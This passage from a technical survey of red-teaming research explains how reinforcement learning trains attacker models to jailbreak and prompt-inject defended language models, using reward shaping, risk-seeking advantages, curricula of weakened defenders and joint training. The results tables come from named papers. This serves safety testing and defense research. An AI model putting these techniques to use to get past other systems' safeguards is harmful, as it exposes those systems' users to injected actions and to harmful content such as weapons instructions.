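The bonus has a strength of 0.01 when every attack fails, 0.0055 when a quarter succeed and 0.001 when half or more succeed. It applies only while the attacker's entropy is below 0.5, which helps keep the attacks coherent.

The second change multiplies the advantage of every successful attack by

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1)(τ − r̄)/τ

where r̄ is now the average reward in the attack's own group. At or above the threshold, γ is 1 and has no effect. Failed attacks keep their ordinary advantages.

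If a group of 15 has one success, the average reward is 1/15, or about 0.067. With the paper's γ_max of 5, γ = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.067)/0.5, which is about 4.47. This multiplier raises the success's advantage from 3.74 to 16.7. The 14 failures still have a combined advantage of −3.74, so the success now outweighs them by more than four to one instead of balancing them.

| Successes among 15 | Multiplier | Ordinary advantage of each success | Advantage after multiplying |
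|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No successes | No successes |
| 1 | 4.47 | 3.74 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The multiplier applies to a judge's false positives as well as to real successes. If the judge wrongly labels one failure in a group as a success, training reinforces that attack's wording more than four times as strongly as standard GRPO would.

Yin and colleagues tested the two changes separately against Meta-SecAlign-8B. The table gives the average ASR@1 over 13 benchmarks.

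| Training method | ASR@1 |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| Multiplier only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

The multiplier does little by itself, probably because the attacker stops exploring before it has found enough successes to multiply. When the entropy bonus keeps it exploring, the multiplier adds 30 percentage points. *PISmith* also drops standard GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. This cannot explain most of the improvement, since the version with the multiplier but no entropy bonus also lacked the penalty and still did poorly.

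The attacker's instructions for these benchmarks included a hint about the general way to present the injection. Every reinforcement learning method in the comparison used the same instructions, so the comparison is fair, but an attacker without the hint might find far fewer early successes.

The method also worked well against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests a single decision by an agent. It reached an ASR@1 of 95%, compared with 11% for standard GRPO. RL-Hammer, which trains against an undefended model and a defended one together, reached 86%. The fixed templates never succeeded.

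Against the same defender on AgentDojo, where the agent has to complete a longer task and fill in the details of each action correctly, *PISmith*'s ASR@1 was only 24%. Adding more varied training tasks raised it to 52%. The attacker therefore needs sufficiently varied training tasks as well as better use of rare successes.

### When there is nothing to multiply

When all 15 attacks fail (the first row of the multiplier table), the multiplier is at its maximum of 5 but there is no success to multiply, and the entropy bonus doesn't indicate which attacks came closer. *PISmith* later had a success rate of 0% against GPT-5.6 models.

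AutoInject's comparison score would still give those 15 failures different rewards. After normalisation, the resulting update could be as strong as one from a group with several real successes. The attacker would move towards whatever the feedback model scored higher, which could bring it closer to a first success or take it further away.

A comparison bonus could guide the attacker until its first verified successes, and a multiplier could then help it learn from them. The multiplier should apply only to verified successes, because otherwise it would also amplify the feedback model's mistakes.

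### Favouring the best attempts in a group

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a graded reward with extra weight on the best attacks. Its attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, gets 120 attempts at each jailbreak goal. It writes them in rounds and updates a small set of added weights after each round. These weights start from zero again for each new goal.

The largest part of the reward comes from a classifier that estimates the probability that the defender fulfilled the harmful request. An attack succeeds only if this probability passes a threshold, but the reward uses the probability itself, so an answer rated at 30% earns more than one rated at 10% even though both are failures. Smaller parts depend on how convincing and specific the answer is and on whether the defender engaged with the request. The program reduces the credit for convincing and specific answers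 if the attack has drifted from its goal.

Hu and colleagues also change how the attacker learns from these rewards. One successful attack is enough to break a goal, so they care more about the best attempt than the average one. They replace GRPO's advantage with

Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ) − 1/n

where n is the number of attacks in the update. This is a risk-seeking objective, because it favours a few very good attempts over many fairly good ones. A higher β concentrates the weight on the best attacks, and the program raises β from one round to the next. The table compares the two formulas for four made-up rewards.

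| Reward | GRPO advantage | Risk-seeking, β = 1 | Risk-seeking, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.18 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.51 | −0.12 | −0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| 2.0 | 1.52 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

GRPO makes the second-best attack more likely because its reward is above average. The risk-seeking formula makes only the best one more likely.

The new formula also makes tiny differences between graded rewards matter less, because it does not divide by the standard deviation. If seven attacks score 0 and an eighth scores 0.005, the eighth gets an advantage of about 0.0005 with β = 1, compared with 2.6 under GRPO. Some optimisers rescale small gradients, which could undo part of this benefit.

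Good attacks may not appear again after the weights change, so the program keeps the best attack from each earlier round and includes the top two in later updates.

Hu and colleagues compared this method with a frozen attacker that also had 120 attempts per goal. Across 12 combinations of defender and attack method, the average success rate was 55.9% with the frozen attacker and 72.4% with this method, with gains of 9 to 23 percentage points. They then changed one component at a time, using Llama-3-8B as the defender.

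| Version | ASR within 120 attempts |
|---|---|
| Full method | 66.0% |
| GRPO advantages instead of risk-seeking ones | 50.0% |
| No classifier probability in the reward | 46.0% |
| No reuse of earlier attacks | 46.0% |
| Frozen attacker | 49.0% |

Each of the three changes brought the success rate back to about the level of the frozen attacker. The graded reward based on the classifier's probability and the extra weight on the best attempts were therefore of little use without each other.

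The classifier helps determine both the reward and the final success rate, so the attacker could have learned to exploit its mistakes. Hu and colleagues checked this by having a Gemini model judge a set of the answers again, and the trained attacker still did better than the frozen one.

It also broke 23% to 69% of the goals on which the frozen attacker had failed all 120 times. A second run of the frozen attacker might have broken some of those goals by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain on Llama-3-8B, where the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts, or roughly 2,000 per goal, to reach the same success rate.

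## Training the attacker on a sequence of harder defenders

A curriculum changes what the attacker trains on, whereas the methods so far change its reward or how it learns from that reward. Training starts with tasks the attacker already completes occasionally and moves to harder versions as the attacker improves. The difficulty can come from the defender, the goal or the format of the attack. Each stage starts from the attacker produced by the previous stage, which is called a warm start.

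In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write prompt injections against a curriculum of increasingly hard defenders. The attacker's instructions, training tasks and learning algorithm stay the same throughout. The algorithm, which Yin and colleagues developed for *PISmith*, needs some successful attacks to learn from, so the curriculum has to supply the first ones.

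### Choosing the next defender

The guiding rule is that the attacker must already succeed sometimes against the next defender. More precisely, the chance that a group of attacks is informative must reach some minimum at the start of every stage. Yin and colleagues don't set a value for that minimum. They check whether the attacker has any successes at all, using this procedure:

1. Freeze the current attacker.
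2. Measure its ASR on the training tasks against the final defender and the available intermediate ones.
3. If the ASR against the final defender is above zero, choose that defender. Otherwise, choose the most robust intermediate defender with an ASR above zero.
4. Train the attacker against the chosen defender.
5. Repeat until the attacker has trained against the final defender. If the ASR is zero against every candidate, stop, because the curriculum has no next stage.

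Choosing the most robust defender that passes the test avoids unnecessary stages. The test also takes much less compute than a failed training run. In the case Yin and colleagues report, the test took ten attempts at each of 180 tasks.

Requiring only an ASR above zero is a weak test. One success in 1,800 attempts would pass it, and so would one mistake by the judge, but either would leave the attacker with very few informative groups. A cautious developer could require successes on several different tasks.

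### Results against GPT-5.6

Yin and colleagues used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt injection cases in which an agent shops, works on GitHub or handles everyday tasks. They trained the attacker on the 180 GitHub cases and tested it on all 560, giving it ten attempts at each. The final defenders were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI had already hardened GPT-5.6 by training it on attacks from GPT-Red.

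| Final defender | Defenders in training order | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna only | 0% | 0% |
| Luna | GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Luna | GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra | Terra only | 0% | 0% |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The attacker's success depended almost entirely on the choice of intermediate defender. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-nano raised ASR@10 against Luna from 1.4% to 87.5%, with the same number of stages. Adding Luna before Terra raised ASR@10 against Terra from 1.6% to 45.0%, but that sequence also included an extra training stage, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of Luna as cleanly. The attacker kept its earlier skill through the final stage, and its ASR@10 against Luna rose further, to 93.8%.

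The test included the 180 cases from training, which somewhat inflates the attacker's success rate. On the other 380 cases, ASR@10 was about 85% against Luna and 39% against Terra, calculated from the results for each domain. The attackers also succeeded on AgentDojo, which was not used in their training. The Luna attacker reached an ASR@10 of 72.5% and the Terra attacker 29.9%, each against the defender it had trained on last.

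### Why easy-to-hard order is not enough

The sequence from GPT-4o-mini to Luna also runs from weak to strong, but it failed. Yin and colleagues compared what the attackers wrote for one GitHub task. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini tried to cancel the user's request and replace it with another. This may work on weak defenders, but developers train robust models to reject text that openly contradicts the user. The attackers trained on GPT-5-nano and then on GPT-5.6 models wrote text that appeared compatible with the user's request. A single task is limited evidence, but this difference could plausibly explain the results in the table.

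A defender can therefore be too weak to be a useful first stage. The attacker gets plenty of reward, but for attacks that will bring no reward against later defenders. Hand-written templates rarely worked against GPT-5-nano in Chen and colleagues' tests, so it was hard enough to rule out the crudest approaches.

Training on an unsuitable defender can make the attacker weaker than it was before. Nellessen and Kachman took the attacker they had trained against a Qwen2.5 agent and tested it on other models, with 100 attempts at each of their 41 difficult tasks. The table compares its results with those of the same attacker before training.

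| Defender | ASR@1 before training | ASR@1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0% |

The training helped against the first two defenders and hurt against the other three. If Claude 3 Haiku had been the next defender, the untrained attacker would have passed the test for starting a new stage, and the trained one would have failed it. The earlier stage would therefore have turned sparse reward into a cold start. These attacks took place in direct conversation with the agent, so the results may not apply to injections hidden in web pages or files. Even so, they are a reason for developers to measure transfer rather than infer it from a ranking of defenders.

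### How few successes are enough

Before the Terra stage, Yin and colleagues tested two frozen attackers on the 180 training tasks. The attacker that had trained only against GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts. The one that had then trained against Luna succeeded about 34 times across 11 tasks, for an ASR@1 of 1.9% and an ASR@10 of 6.1%.

If every task had been equally easy to break, an ASR@1 of 1.9% would have produced an ASR@10 of

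1 − (1 − 0.019)¹⁰ ≈ 17.5%

or about 31 tasks. The actual figure was a third of that, so the successes were concentrated. On the 11 tasks with any success, the attacker succeeded in roughly 31% of its attempts.

This concentration reduces the number of informative groups. With groups of 15, the size in *PISmith*, about a quarter of the groups would have been informative if every task had the same chance of success, compared with about 6% if the attacker could break only those 11 tasks. The attacker may also have been able to break some of the other 169 tasks, but too rarely to succeed in ten attempts.

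This was still enough for the attacker to learn from. After the Terra stage, its ASR@10 on the same 180 tasks was 58.3%, so it could break far more than the original 11. What it learned from its successes evidently worked on other tasks too.

The attacker with no successes also went through the Terra stage and finished with an ASR@10 of 2.2% on the GitHub tasks. It therefore found a few successes during or after training, but too few or too late to learn much from them. The experiment shows that 34 successes can be enough to start a stage, but it does not establish the minimum, which lies somewhere between zero and 34.

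### Making weaker copies of the same defender

Yin and colleagues depended on models that other companies had already released. Researchers who have the defender's weights can make their own intermediate defenders. *Auto-RT* (2025), an early example, used intermediate models to reward the attacker more often and compared six candidates for that role. Later that year, *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker on three copies of a defender, each with its safety weakened by a different amount, starting with the weakest copy.

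In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński and colleagues make the steps between copies finer. They first fine-tuned the defender on compliant answers to 2,704 harmful or borderline requests, until it rarely refused. The fine-tuning stored all its changes in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. Scaling the adapter then gives defenders of intermediate difficulty:

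defender's weights = original weights + α × adapter's changes

At α = 1 the defender rarely refuses, and at α = 0 it is the original model. The standard curriculum uses values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Burzyński and colleagues confirmed, with Gemma 4 as the defender, that the refusal rate on HarmBench rises as α falls.

At each step, the attacker writes 64 attacks, and a judge scores the defender's answers from 0 to 100. Once the average score in a group reaches 60, the attacker moves on to the next defender. In the run that Burzyński and colleagues show in detail, the reward dropped after each move and then recovered.

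This rule requires the attacker to master the current defender before advancing, while the rule in *Climbing the Hill* requires only that it has a chance against the next one. Mastering the current defender shows that the attacker is ready for the next only if the next is not much harder. Burzyński and colleagues tested this on one behaviour, with three runs per setting. When α went from 1 to 0.5 and then straight to 0, all three runs reached the original defender and failed there. Curricula with five or ten steps worked about equally well. When the attacker could advance at an average score of only 20, one run stalled before reaching the original defender. Thresholds from 40 to 90 all led to high scores, although 90 took nearly twice as many training steps as 60.

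A very strong penalty for drifting from the original attacker caused two of three runs to fail. With no penalty, the scores stayed high but the attacker's entropy collapsed in two of three runs, which could be a problem if the attacker later faced a different defender.

#### Results on behaviours with no early successes

Burzyński and colleagues tested the curriculum on the same single behaviours as the propensity bound (PRBO), which were requests for instructions to make chemical weapons, explosives or illegal drugs. They chose four for each defender because about 5,100 early attempts at each behaviour had all failed. With the weakened copy, the estimated chance of at least one success in 16 attempts was 89% or higher for every chosen behaviour. The original defender therefore failed to comply mostly because of its safety training, not because it lacked the knowledge.

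The table compares the curriculum with PRBO and with training directly against the original defender. It gives the success rate against the original defender for each behaviour, averaged over three runs.

| Defender | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 without reasoning | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 10% | 0.4%, 11%, 0.9%, 50% |
| Gemma 4 with reasoning | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 11%, 0.3%, 5%, 34% |
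| GPT-OSS-120B | 0%, 0%, 16%, 0% | 0.1% or less on all four | 26%, 61%, 59%, 33% |

The curriculum had the highest average in all 12 combinations, but some of its averages were very low, and some runs against Gemma had no successes. This is partly because an answer counted as a success only if it met all six criteria for practical detail. On the behaviour with a success rate of 0.4%, 78.5% of attempts met at least four of the six. The attacker had largely overcome the defender's refusals but rarely got a complete answer.

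GPT-OSS-120B was both the judge and one of the defenders. Five other models judged its answers more strictly than it did, so Burzyński and colleagues suggest treating the results for that defender as upper estimates.

Direct training had one real success, reaching an average of 16% on a behaviour that 5,120 earlier attempts had failed to elicit. A full run makes 25,600 attempts, so it has more chances to find a rare success. The judge also gives partial credit, so the attacker could have started learning from incomplete answers.

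The curriculum seems to help mainly when direct training produces no first successes. Burzyński and colleagues also attacked GPT-OSS-120B on the four behaviours they had chosen for Gemma, without screening them for difficulty against GPT-OSS-120B. On three, direct training matched or slightly beat the curriculum, with success rates of 86% to 91% compared with 81% to 88%. On the fourth, direct training never succeeded, while the curriculum reached a 71% success rate.

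#### Co-training as a curriculum

In co-training, the defender gets harder to attack without anyone planning a sequence. Wallace and colleagues describe the repeated dips and recoveries in GPT-Red's controlled experiments as a useful curriculum for both models. Each defender update is usually small, so the attacker can often still break the new version some of the time. If the defender improves too quickly, the attacker faces the same kind of jump in difficulty that made the shortest curriculum of weakened copies fail.

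A developer could then test the stalled attacker against versions of the defender saved earlier in the run. The strongest version the attacker can still break would be a natural opponent for resuming training. None of the co-training projects above reports trying this, but saving earlier versions takes few resources, and these versions are more closely related to the final defender than most models from other companies.

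### Choosing goals of suitable difficulty

A curriculum can also keep the defender fixed and vary the goals. Goals with intermediate success rates are most likely to produce informative groups.

Nellessen and Kachman chose their training tasks on this principle. They had the untrained attacker try 575 variants of forbidden tasks 100 times each, and kept 70 on which it succeeded 6% to 20% of the time. They also required that more than half of the failures on each task include a refusal, since an agent may fail at a forbidden task just because the task is too difficult. Training on such tasks would teach the attacker to give clearer instructions rather than to get past the agent's safety training.

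The attacker later did well on 41 harder tasks, but Nellessen and Kachman had excluded any task with no successes in 100 attempts before training. The experiment therefore does not show whether medium goals can prepare an attacker for goals on which it has never succeeded.

A fixed set of medium-difficulty goals becomes easier as the attacker improves, so it needs new goals to keep learning. About 56% of groups of 16 are informative when the attacker succeeds on a goal 95% of the time, but only 15% are when it succeeds 99% of the time.

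Liu and colleagues, who test the safety filters of a financial company's models, start the attacker on specific goals, which give it more guidance. As the attacker's successes accumulate, they add harder, more abstract goals, which leave it more freedom to choose an approach. They did not measure how much this curriculum contributed.

The same system leaves out groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001. It also adds 0.1 to the standard deviation when calculating advantages, which limits the effect of trivial differences. In the earlier example of seven refusals scoring 0 and an eighth scoring 0.005, the added 0.1 would cut the eighth's advantage from about 2.6 to about 0.04.

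#### The cost of dropping uninformative groups

Leaving out groups in which every reward is the same avoids updates that carry no information about success, but it also changes which goals the attacker learns from. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines this effect in reinforcement learning outside red teaming, where problems the model consistently solves or fails disappear from training.

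The paper also tested whether GRPO's normalisation further reduces the influence of hard problems when they do produce mixed results. The scaling factor was instead about 17% larger for hard problems than for easy ones, so hard problems lost influence because they rarely produced mixed results.

A red-teaming attacker's goals drop out of training when every attempt fails, and these are the goals on which the defender appears strongest. Training then concentrates on weaknesses that the attacker has already begun to find. A goal that the attacker always fails at early on may become achievable once it has learned from other goals, so a developer who removes such goals should test them again later.

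Training on a mixture of goals can have a similar benefit without ordering them. When Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on eight behaviours at once, the curriculum of weakened copies did not help against GPT-OSS-120B, probably because the easier behaviours already supplied the first successes. The attacker reached 54.3% on new behaviours with the curriculum and 56.4% with direct training. Against Gemma 4, the curriculum still helped, reaching 44.2% compared with 7.0% for direct training.

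### From one message to several

A conversation gives the attacker more ways to reach its goal, but also many more possibilities to explore. The defender can answer each message in different ways, and its answer changes what the attacker should write next. *SEMA* (2026) avoids much of this complexity by having the attacker write all its messages before seeing any of the defender's answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a curriculum instead. They first train the attacker to write single messages, so that it learns to stop refusing the task and to write effective prompts. They then train it on conversations, where it learns to adapt to the defender's answers and build towards its goal. For co-training, they start with the single-message attacker.

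The table shows the ASR against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench. The conversations in this test had up to five attacker messages.

| Attacker | Single message, untrained | Single message, trained | Conversation, untrained | Conversation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 15.8% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 23.3% | 79.1% | 59.1% | 90.0% |

Both the trained and untrained attackers did best in conversations, since several messages give an attacker more chances to succeed. Neither format was a cold start, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare their two-stage approach with training on conversations from the beginning. Their ablation did not test this either, because it only removed the attacker's head start in co-training. The table therefore shows that the two-stage approach works, but not that the first stage was necessary.

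The attacker from *SEMA*, which writes every message in advance, worked about as well as AdvGRPO's. With the same 14-billion-parameter base model, it reached 92.5% on AdvBench, compared with 90.0% for AdvGRPO, and 84.5% on HarmBench, compared with 91.0%.

Longer conversations do not always lead to more elaborate attacks. Nellessen and Kachman allowed their attacker up to three messages, but it settled on short attacks that usually worked in a single message. A curriculum of conversation formats adds little when one message is enough.

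### What a curriculum needs

A curriculum of defenders only works if suitable intermediate models exist. Yin and colleagues could reach Terra because they had access to Luna, a less robust model from the same family. If every available model is either too weak for training useful attacks or too strong for the current attacker, the procedure fails. Weakened copies of the defender avoid this problem, but making them requires the defender's weights. The copies also vary mainly in how readily the model refuses, so if a separate filter is blocking the attacks, they don't give the attacker an easier filter to train against.

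Each stage also relies on attacks transferring from one defender to the next. A curriculum may therefore steer the attacker towards weaknesses that many models share rather than those specific to the final defender. The final stage can correct this only if the attacker succeeds often enough there to keep learning.

A trained attacker can be reused against new defenders if it transfers well. Yin and colleagues tested the attacker from the Terra stage on six models it had not trained against, and its ASR@10 ranged from 21.8% to 95.4%. The untrained attacker failed on five of these models and had an ASR@10 of 0.2% on the sixth, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. On that model, the trained attacker started at 35.5% and reached 82.3% after one more stage of training, so it did not need a new curriculum. It then reached 73.9% against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3 without training against it.

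The remaining limit is cost, because every attack in every stage requires a response from the defender, and the most robust models are often the most expensive to query. Burzyński and colleagues estimate that a run using open-weight models cost them about $50 for one behaviour and $200 for several. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. The attacker they trained against Terra already had an ASR@1 of 7.9% and an ASR@10 of 16.7% against Sol on the GitHub tasks, higher than the 1.9% and 6.1% from which training against Terra had succeeded.

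## Training against weakened and robust defenders at the same time

A curriculum gives the attacker one defender at a time. Some projects instead use several defenders in the same training run, including at least one that the attacker can already beat. The attacker then keeps earning some reward even when the hardest defender blocks every attack.

### Scoring each attack on two defenders

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, introduced RL-Hammer, which trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write prompt injections. The training program sends each attack to a robust defender and an easy one, usually an undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The attacker earns:

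- 1 if the attack beats both defenders
- α if it beats only the robust one
- 1 − α if it beats only the easy one
- 0 if it beats neither

Wen and colleagues describe the reward as the fraction of defenders an attack beats, so α is 0.5. The table shows how this reward affects a group of eight attacks under GRPO.

| Outcome | Advantages, robust defender only | Advantages, averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
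| Three beat the easy defender, none beats the robust one | 0 for all eight | 1.29 for the three, −0.77 for the other five |
| The same, but one of the three also beats the robust defender | 2.65 for that one, −0.38 for the other seven | 2.12 for that one, 0.71 for the other two, −0.71 for the remaining five |
| All eight beat the easy defender, none beats the robust one | 0 for all eight | 0 for all eight |

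In the first row, including the easy defender gives different scores to attacks that would otherwise all score zero. In the last row, every attack earns 0.5, so the signal is gone again. The easy defender therefore helps only until the attacker can beat it consistently, and by then the attacker needs to have found an attack that works on the robust defender.

The averaged reward can also steer the attacker away from the robust defender. An attack that always beats the easy defender and never beats the robust one earns 0.5 on average, while an attack that beats the robust defender 40% of the time and the easy one 30% of the time earns only 0.35. With α at 0.8, the first attack earns 0.2 and the second earns 0.38, so training would favor the second. Raising α should do little harm early in training, because while only the easy defender can be beaten, GRPO turns a reward of 0.2 into the same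 advantages as a reward of 0.5. The paper's ablations do not vary α.

### What RL-Hammer achieved

When Wen and colleagues trained an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B alone, the attacker's reward stayed close to zero. Training on an easy defender first and then on GPT-4o also failed. But partway through training on the easy defender, the attacker occasionally wrote attacks that also worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. Joint training can reinforce such attacks as soon as they appear, whereas a curriculum that waits for the attacker to master the easy defender may lose them.

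The next table gives the success rate on 100 test cases from InjecAgent.

| Defender tested | Attacker trained on Llama 3.1 only | Attacker trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 77% |

When Wen and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-5, they also trained it against GPT-5-mini. The attacker succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-5 and 29% of the time against GPT-5-mini, so some attacks that beat a stronger model fail against a weaker one.

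RL-Hammer also differs from standard GRPO in that it drops the penalty for drifting from the original model and gives no reward to attacks in the wrong format. The ablations support the joint reward itself, since training with it raised the reward on both defenders, while the reward under direct training stayed near zero. With an all-or-nothing version of the joint reward, the attacker learned much more slowly and produced weaker attacks.

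The method has done less well on some other tasks. On the 13 benchmarks that Yin and colleagues used to test *PISmith* against Meta-SecAlign-8B, RL-Hammer's average ASR@1 was 48%, compared with 87% for *PISmith*. On one benchmark, where the user asks for just the answer, RL-Hammer succeeded only 1% of the time.

### Why it failed against GPT-5.6

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained RL-Hammer attackers against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, with an undefended Llama 3.1 model as the easy defender. Both attackers had an ASR@10 of 0% on AgentDyn.

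In *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues had already suggested that RL-Hammer's results were weaker because undefended and strongly defended models may give mismatched training signals. For example, the attacker may earn reward against the undefended model for blunt commands that robust models ignore.

This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it. The example attacks in *Climbing the Hill* are consistent with it, but they come from attackers that trained on one defender after another. A direct test would keep the attacker, tasks and robust defender the same and change only the easy defender.

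Another project did get RL-Hammer to work against Luna. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against both Luna and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort. The attacker succeeded on 36% of InjecAgent test cases with Luna at medium effort and 40% with Luna at low effort. An attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B alone succeeded on 1% with Luna at medium effort.

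The easy defender could explain the better result, but the two experiments also used different attackers and benchmarks. InjecAgent gives the agent only two tools and, in this test, counts an attack as a success if the agent's first action uses the attacker's tool. AgentDyn requires the agent to complete longer tasks. Luna also ran at low effort while Shilov and colleagues' attacker trained, but at medium effort in *Climbing the Hill*. The 0% result therefore does not show that joint training always fails against Luna.

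### Settling for the easy defender

Shilov and colleagues mainly tested a defense called Heads of Security (HoS). A language model has many attention heads, which determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. HoS learns a setting for each head that can reduce that head's attention to untrusted text. The table shows how often RL-Hammer attackers succeeded during training and the average reward this would give at α = 0.5.

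| Robust defender | ASR on robust defender | ASR on easy defender | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign, medium effort | 80.2% | 99.0% | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with HoS, low effort | 40.0% | 100.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with HoS, medium effort | 3.2% | 98.4% | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with HoS | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, the attacker learned to beat the easy defender and made little or no progress on the robust one. Its average reward of about 0.5 could also come from beating both defenders half the time, so a developer needs to record success on each defender separately.

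Little signal remains at these rates. If an attacker beats the easy defender 98.4% of the time, about 88% of groups of eight attacks on that defender contain only successes, and at 100% every group does.

An attacker trained on a less robust defender can beat the final defender more often than one trained on the final defender. At medium effort, the attacker trained on GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign beat the HoS version 10% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the attacker trained on the HoS version. Shilov and colleagues suggest that sparse reward gave the second attacker fewer useful updates. The low-effort results fit this explanation. At low effort, the attacker trained on the HoS version had a much higher success rate in training, and it beat that version more often than the SecAlign attacker did (36% compared with 26%).

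### Auto-RT: weakening the defender itself

An undefended model from another family may have different weaknesses from the robust defender. *Auto-RT* reduces this problem by using a weakened copy of the robust defender instead. It fine-tunes copies of the defender on increasing numbers of harmful answers, then chooses one to train against.

The attacker has two parts. One language model proposes a general jailbreak strategy, and another applies it to a specific harmful request. Only the first one learns. The program sends the finished attack to both the original defender and the weakened copy, and gives the following rewards:

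| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The weakened copy gives a safe answer | 0 |
| Only the weakened copy gives a harmful answer | 1 |
| Both give harmful answers | 2 |

This resembles RL-Hammer's reward multiplied by two, except that an attack that beats only the original defender earns nothing. Such attacks were uncommon in the paper's experiments, because the original usually resisted the attacks that the weakened copy resisted.

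#### Choosing the copy

A weakened copy of the defender that is almost as robust as the original adds little reward, while a badly damaged one may reward attacks unrelated to the original's weaknesses. *Auto-RT* chooses between the copies using a measure called the First Inverse Rate.

Suppose the program tries one attack on six models, ordered from the original to the weakest copy, and records 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. If more fine-tuning always made the model easier to attack, the results might be 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. If they are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third model gave a harmful answer but the fourth, which should be weaker, gave a safe one. The "first inverse" for an attack is the earliest model with a 1 that has a 0 somewhere after it, which here is the third model. A model's First Inverse Rate is the share of attacks for which it is the first inverse.

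The method selects the last copy before this rate rises sharply. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that the harmful training data has disrupted the model more generally. In tests with six copies of each of six defenders, the copy chosen this way gave the best results, and weaker copies did no better.

#### Stopping early

*Auto-RT* also checks each attempt before running a safety evaluation. If the strategy is too similar to earlier ones, or the finished attack no longer matches the original request, the program ends the attempt and gives a penalty. These checks don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so they can't identify a promising failure, but they keep the attacker from earning reward for variety or staying on topic when its attacks fail. An attempt that passes is rewarded only for the harmfulness of the answers.

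The ablation covers ten defenders. The table gives the average success rate of each method's 100 best strategies on requests not used in training.

| Defender | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With early stopping | With weakened copy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2% | 7.4% | 25.3% | 48.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 17.8% | 22.9% | 35.2% | 55.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.1% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
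| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Average of all ten | 18.1% | 20.7% | 26.0% | 36.0% |

The weakened copy helped more than early stopping on average, and the two worked best together. The benefit varied widely across defenders, with almost none on Llama 3 8B. Used alone, the weakened copy made strategies slightly more alike on seven of the ten defenders, while early stopping usually made them more varied.

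In a further test relevant to co-training, the researchers defended each model against the first round of strategies and then attacked it again. Across the ten defenders, the second round of attacks succeeded an average of 14% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning and about 36% with either addition or both. Some of these results are hard to interpret. With early stopping alone, success on Gemma 2 2B rose from 7% before the defense to 48% after it, though a defense should not make a model so much easier to attack.

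*Auto-RT* can also work without access to the defender's weights. For two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, it created the weakened version by putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The attack success rate was between 14% and 15%, compared with about 5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### GPT-Red: a different defender for each task

OpenAI's GPT-Red also trains against many defenders, but with only one defender per task. A specialised attack that works on only one of nine defenders would get a reward of 0.11 if the reward were averaged over all nine, but it gets the full reward when it is assigned to the defender it works on.

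In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, gave it a stronger incentive to probe each one for weaknesses, which it could do by querying the defender before submitting an attack. RL-Hammer's attacker, by contrast, writes its attack without any trial runs and often converges on the same pattern for every goal.

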